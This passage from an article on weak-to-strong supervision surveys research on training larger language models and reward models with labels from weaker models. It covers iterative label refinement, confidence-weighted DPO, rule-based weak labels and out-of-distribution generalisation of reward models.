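A weak model can also judge responses instead of writing them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained larger models on smaller models' labels. They measured how much of the gap the student recovered between the weak labeller's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach if trained on correct labels. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

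Students usually beat their labellers, and on many language tasks they recovered a substantial share of the gap. In reward modelling, where the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, they typically recovered only about a tenth of it. Because these students were reward models, the result does not show how well a policy would write after training on weak labels.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) extended the idea to writing responses. A small model wrote database queries, solutions to mathematics problems and answers to ordinary instructions. Larger models trained to imitate its responses did better than the small model in all four settings, but worse than the same larger models trained on correct examples.

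The larger students then wrote pairs of new responses, and a classifier built on the small model chose between them. Several rounds of DPO on these labels improved the student little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. On GSM8K, DPO helped when the researchers labelled the pairs using the correct answers, so the poor results were largely due to the weak labels.

Changing the KL penalty did not solve the problem. With a weak penalty, the student overoptimised the faulty labels. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the student too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors it had copied from the small model.

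Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to improve the examples that the student imitates:

1. Train a student to imitate the weak demonstrations.
2. Have the student write its own response to each prompt.
3. Ask the weak labeller to compare this response with the original demonstration, and keep the preferred one.
4. Train a new student on the revised set and repeat.

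Refinement worked better than DPO in all four settings. The new student can differ greatly from the old one, because no penalty keeps it close to a policy that has already learned the errors. Imitation probably also averages out some of the remaining mistakes. The researchers got a similar result when people working under time limits wrote the demonstrations and compared the responses. With reliable labels, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

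The simulated labeller may have been especially bad at the comparisons used for DPO. Ye and colleagues trained it to tell correct demonstrations from a small model's poorer attempts, then used it to compare two responses from the same, larger student, which are likely to be closer in quality. In Geng and colleagues' pairs, two models of different sizes wrote the responses, so a crude rule was right more often.

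### Giving more weight to confident labels

A weak labeller's mistakes do less harm if they count for less. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained reward models with 125 or 500 million parameters on 30% of a set of human comparisons and used them to label the rest. If the weak model's scores for two responses differ by $g$, their method multiplies the pair's training loss by

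$$2\sigma(g)-1$$

A gap of 0 gives a weight of 0, a gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, whereas ordinary DPO ignores the size of the gap.

The researchers measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained student's response above its SFT version's response. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the average over four datasets was 70.6% with weighted weak labels and 65.1% with human labels for all the data. For a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student, the figures were 68.8% and 66.4%.

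Those results don't establish that weak labels are better than human ones. The weak labellers agreed with people on only 63 to 69% of pairs, so a reward model may rate a student trained on their labels more highly than people would. Each student also started from an SFT version trained on responses that its own labeller had chosen, so a higher percentage could partly reflect a weaker starting point. Each result comes from a single run.

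The advantage also shrank for the largest Qwen student. On Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, weighted weak labels beat human labels by 9.9 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter student but by only 1.8 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. For the larger student, unweighted weak labels did slightly better than weighted ones.

Confidence weighting reduces the effect of pairs that the labeller scores almost equally, but it cannot detect a bias that the labeller is confident about. In the toy case, the wrong label (C over B) and the right one (B over A) both have a gap of one point, so both get a weight of 0.46.

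Cruder labellers can also help when labels are scarce. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) combined simple rules about length, readability, sentiment and keywords to produce labels. On Anthropic's human comparisons, no single rule was right more than 60% of the time. The combined labels helped reward models trained on few original comparisons, but helped less as that number grew.

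### Weak-to-strong reward models on unfamiliar data

A student that becomes more accurate than its labeller may lose that advantage on other data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained eight-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with one to two billion parameters. They trained on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested the students on others in the same category without further training.

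A Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 points more accurate than its labeller on new examples from that dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. Other students were less accurate than their labellers on unfamiliar data. An ordinary test on held-out examples would not reveal this drop in relative accuracy, which is a problem for a developer who wants a reward model to label harder prompts or prompts of a new kind.

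Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels replaces some of the student's general knowledge with patterns specific to one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal activations move away from those of the original pretrained model. When they trained on UltraFeedback, ANCHOR raised a student's lead over its labeller on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons across the three measures they used.

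The student did not always keep its advantage over its labeller. With ANCHOR, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, another helpfulness dataset, was slightly more accurate than its labeller on that data and clearly more accurate on UltraFeedback. But on Anthropic's helpfulness data, it was 2.61 points less accurate than the labeller, a much smaller model.
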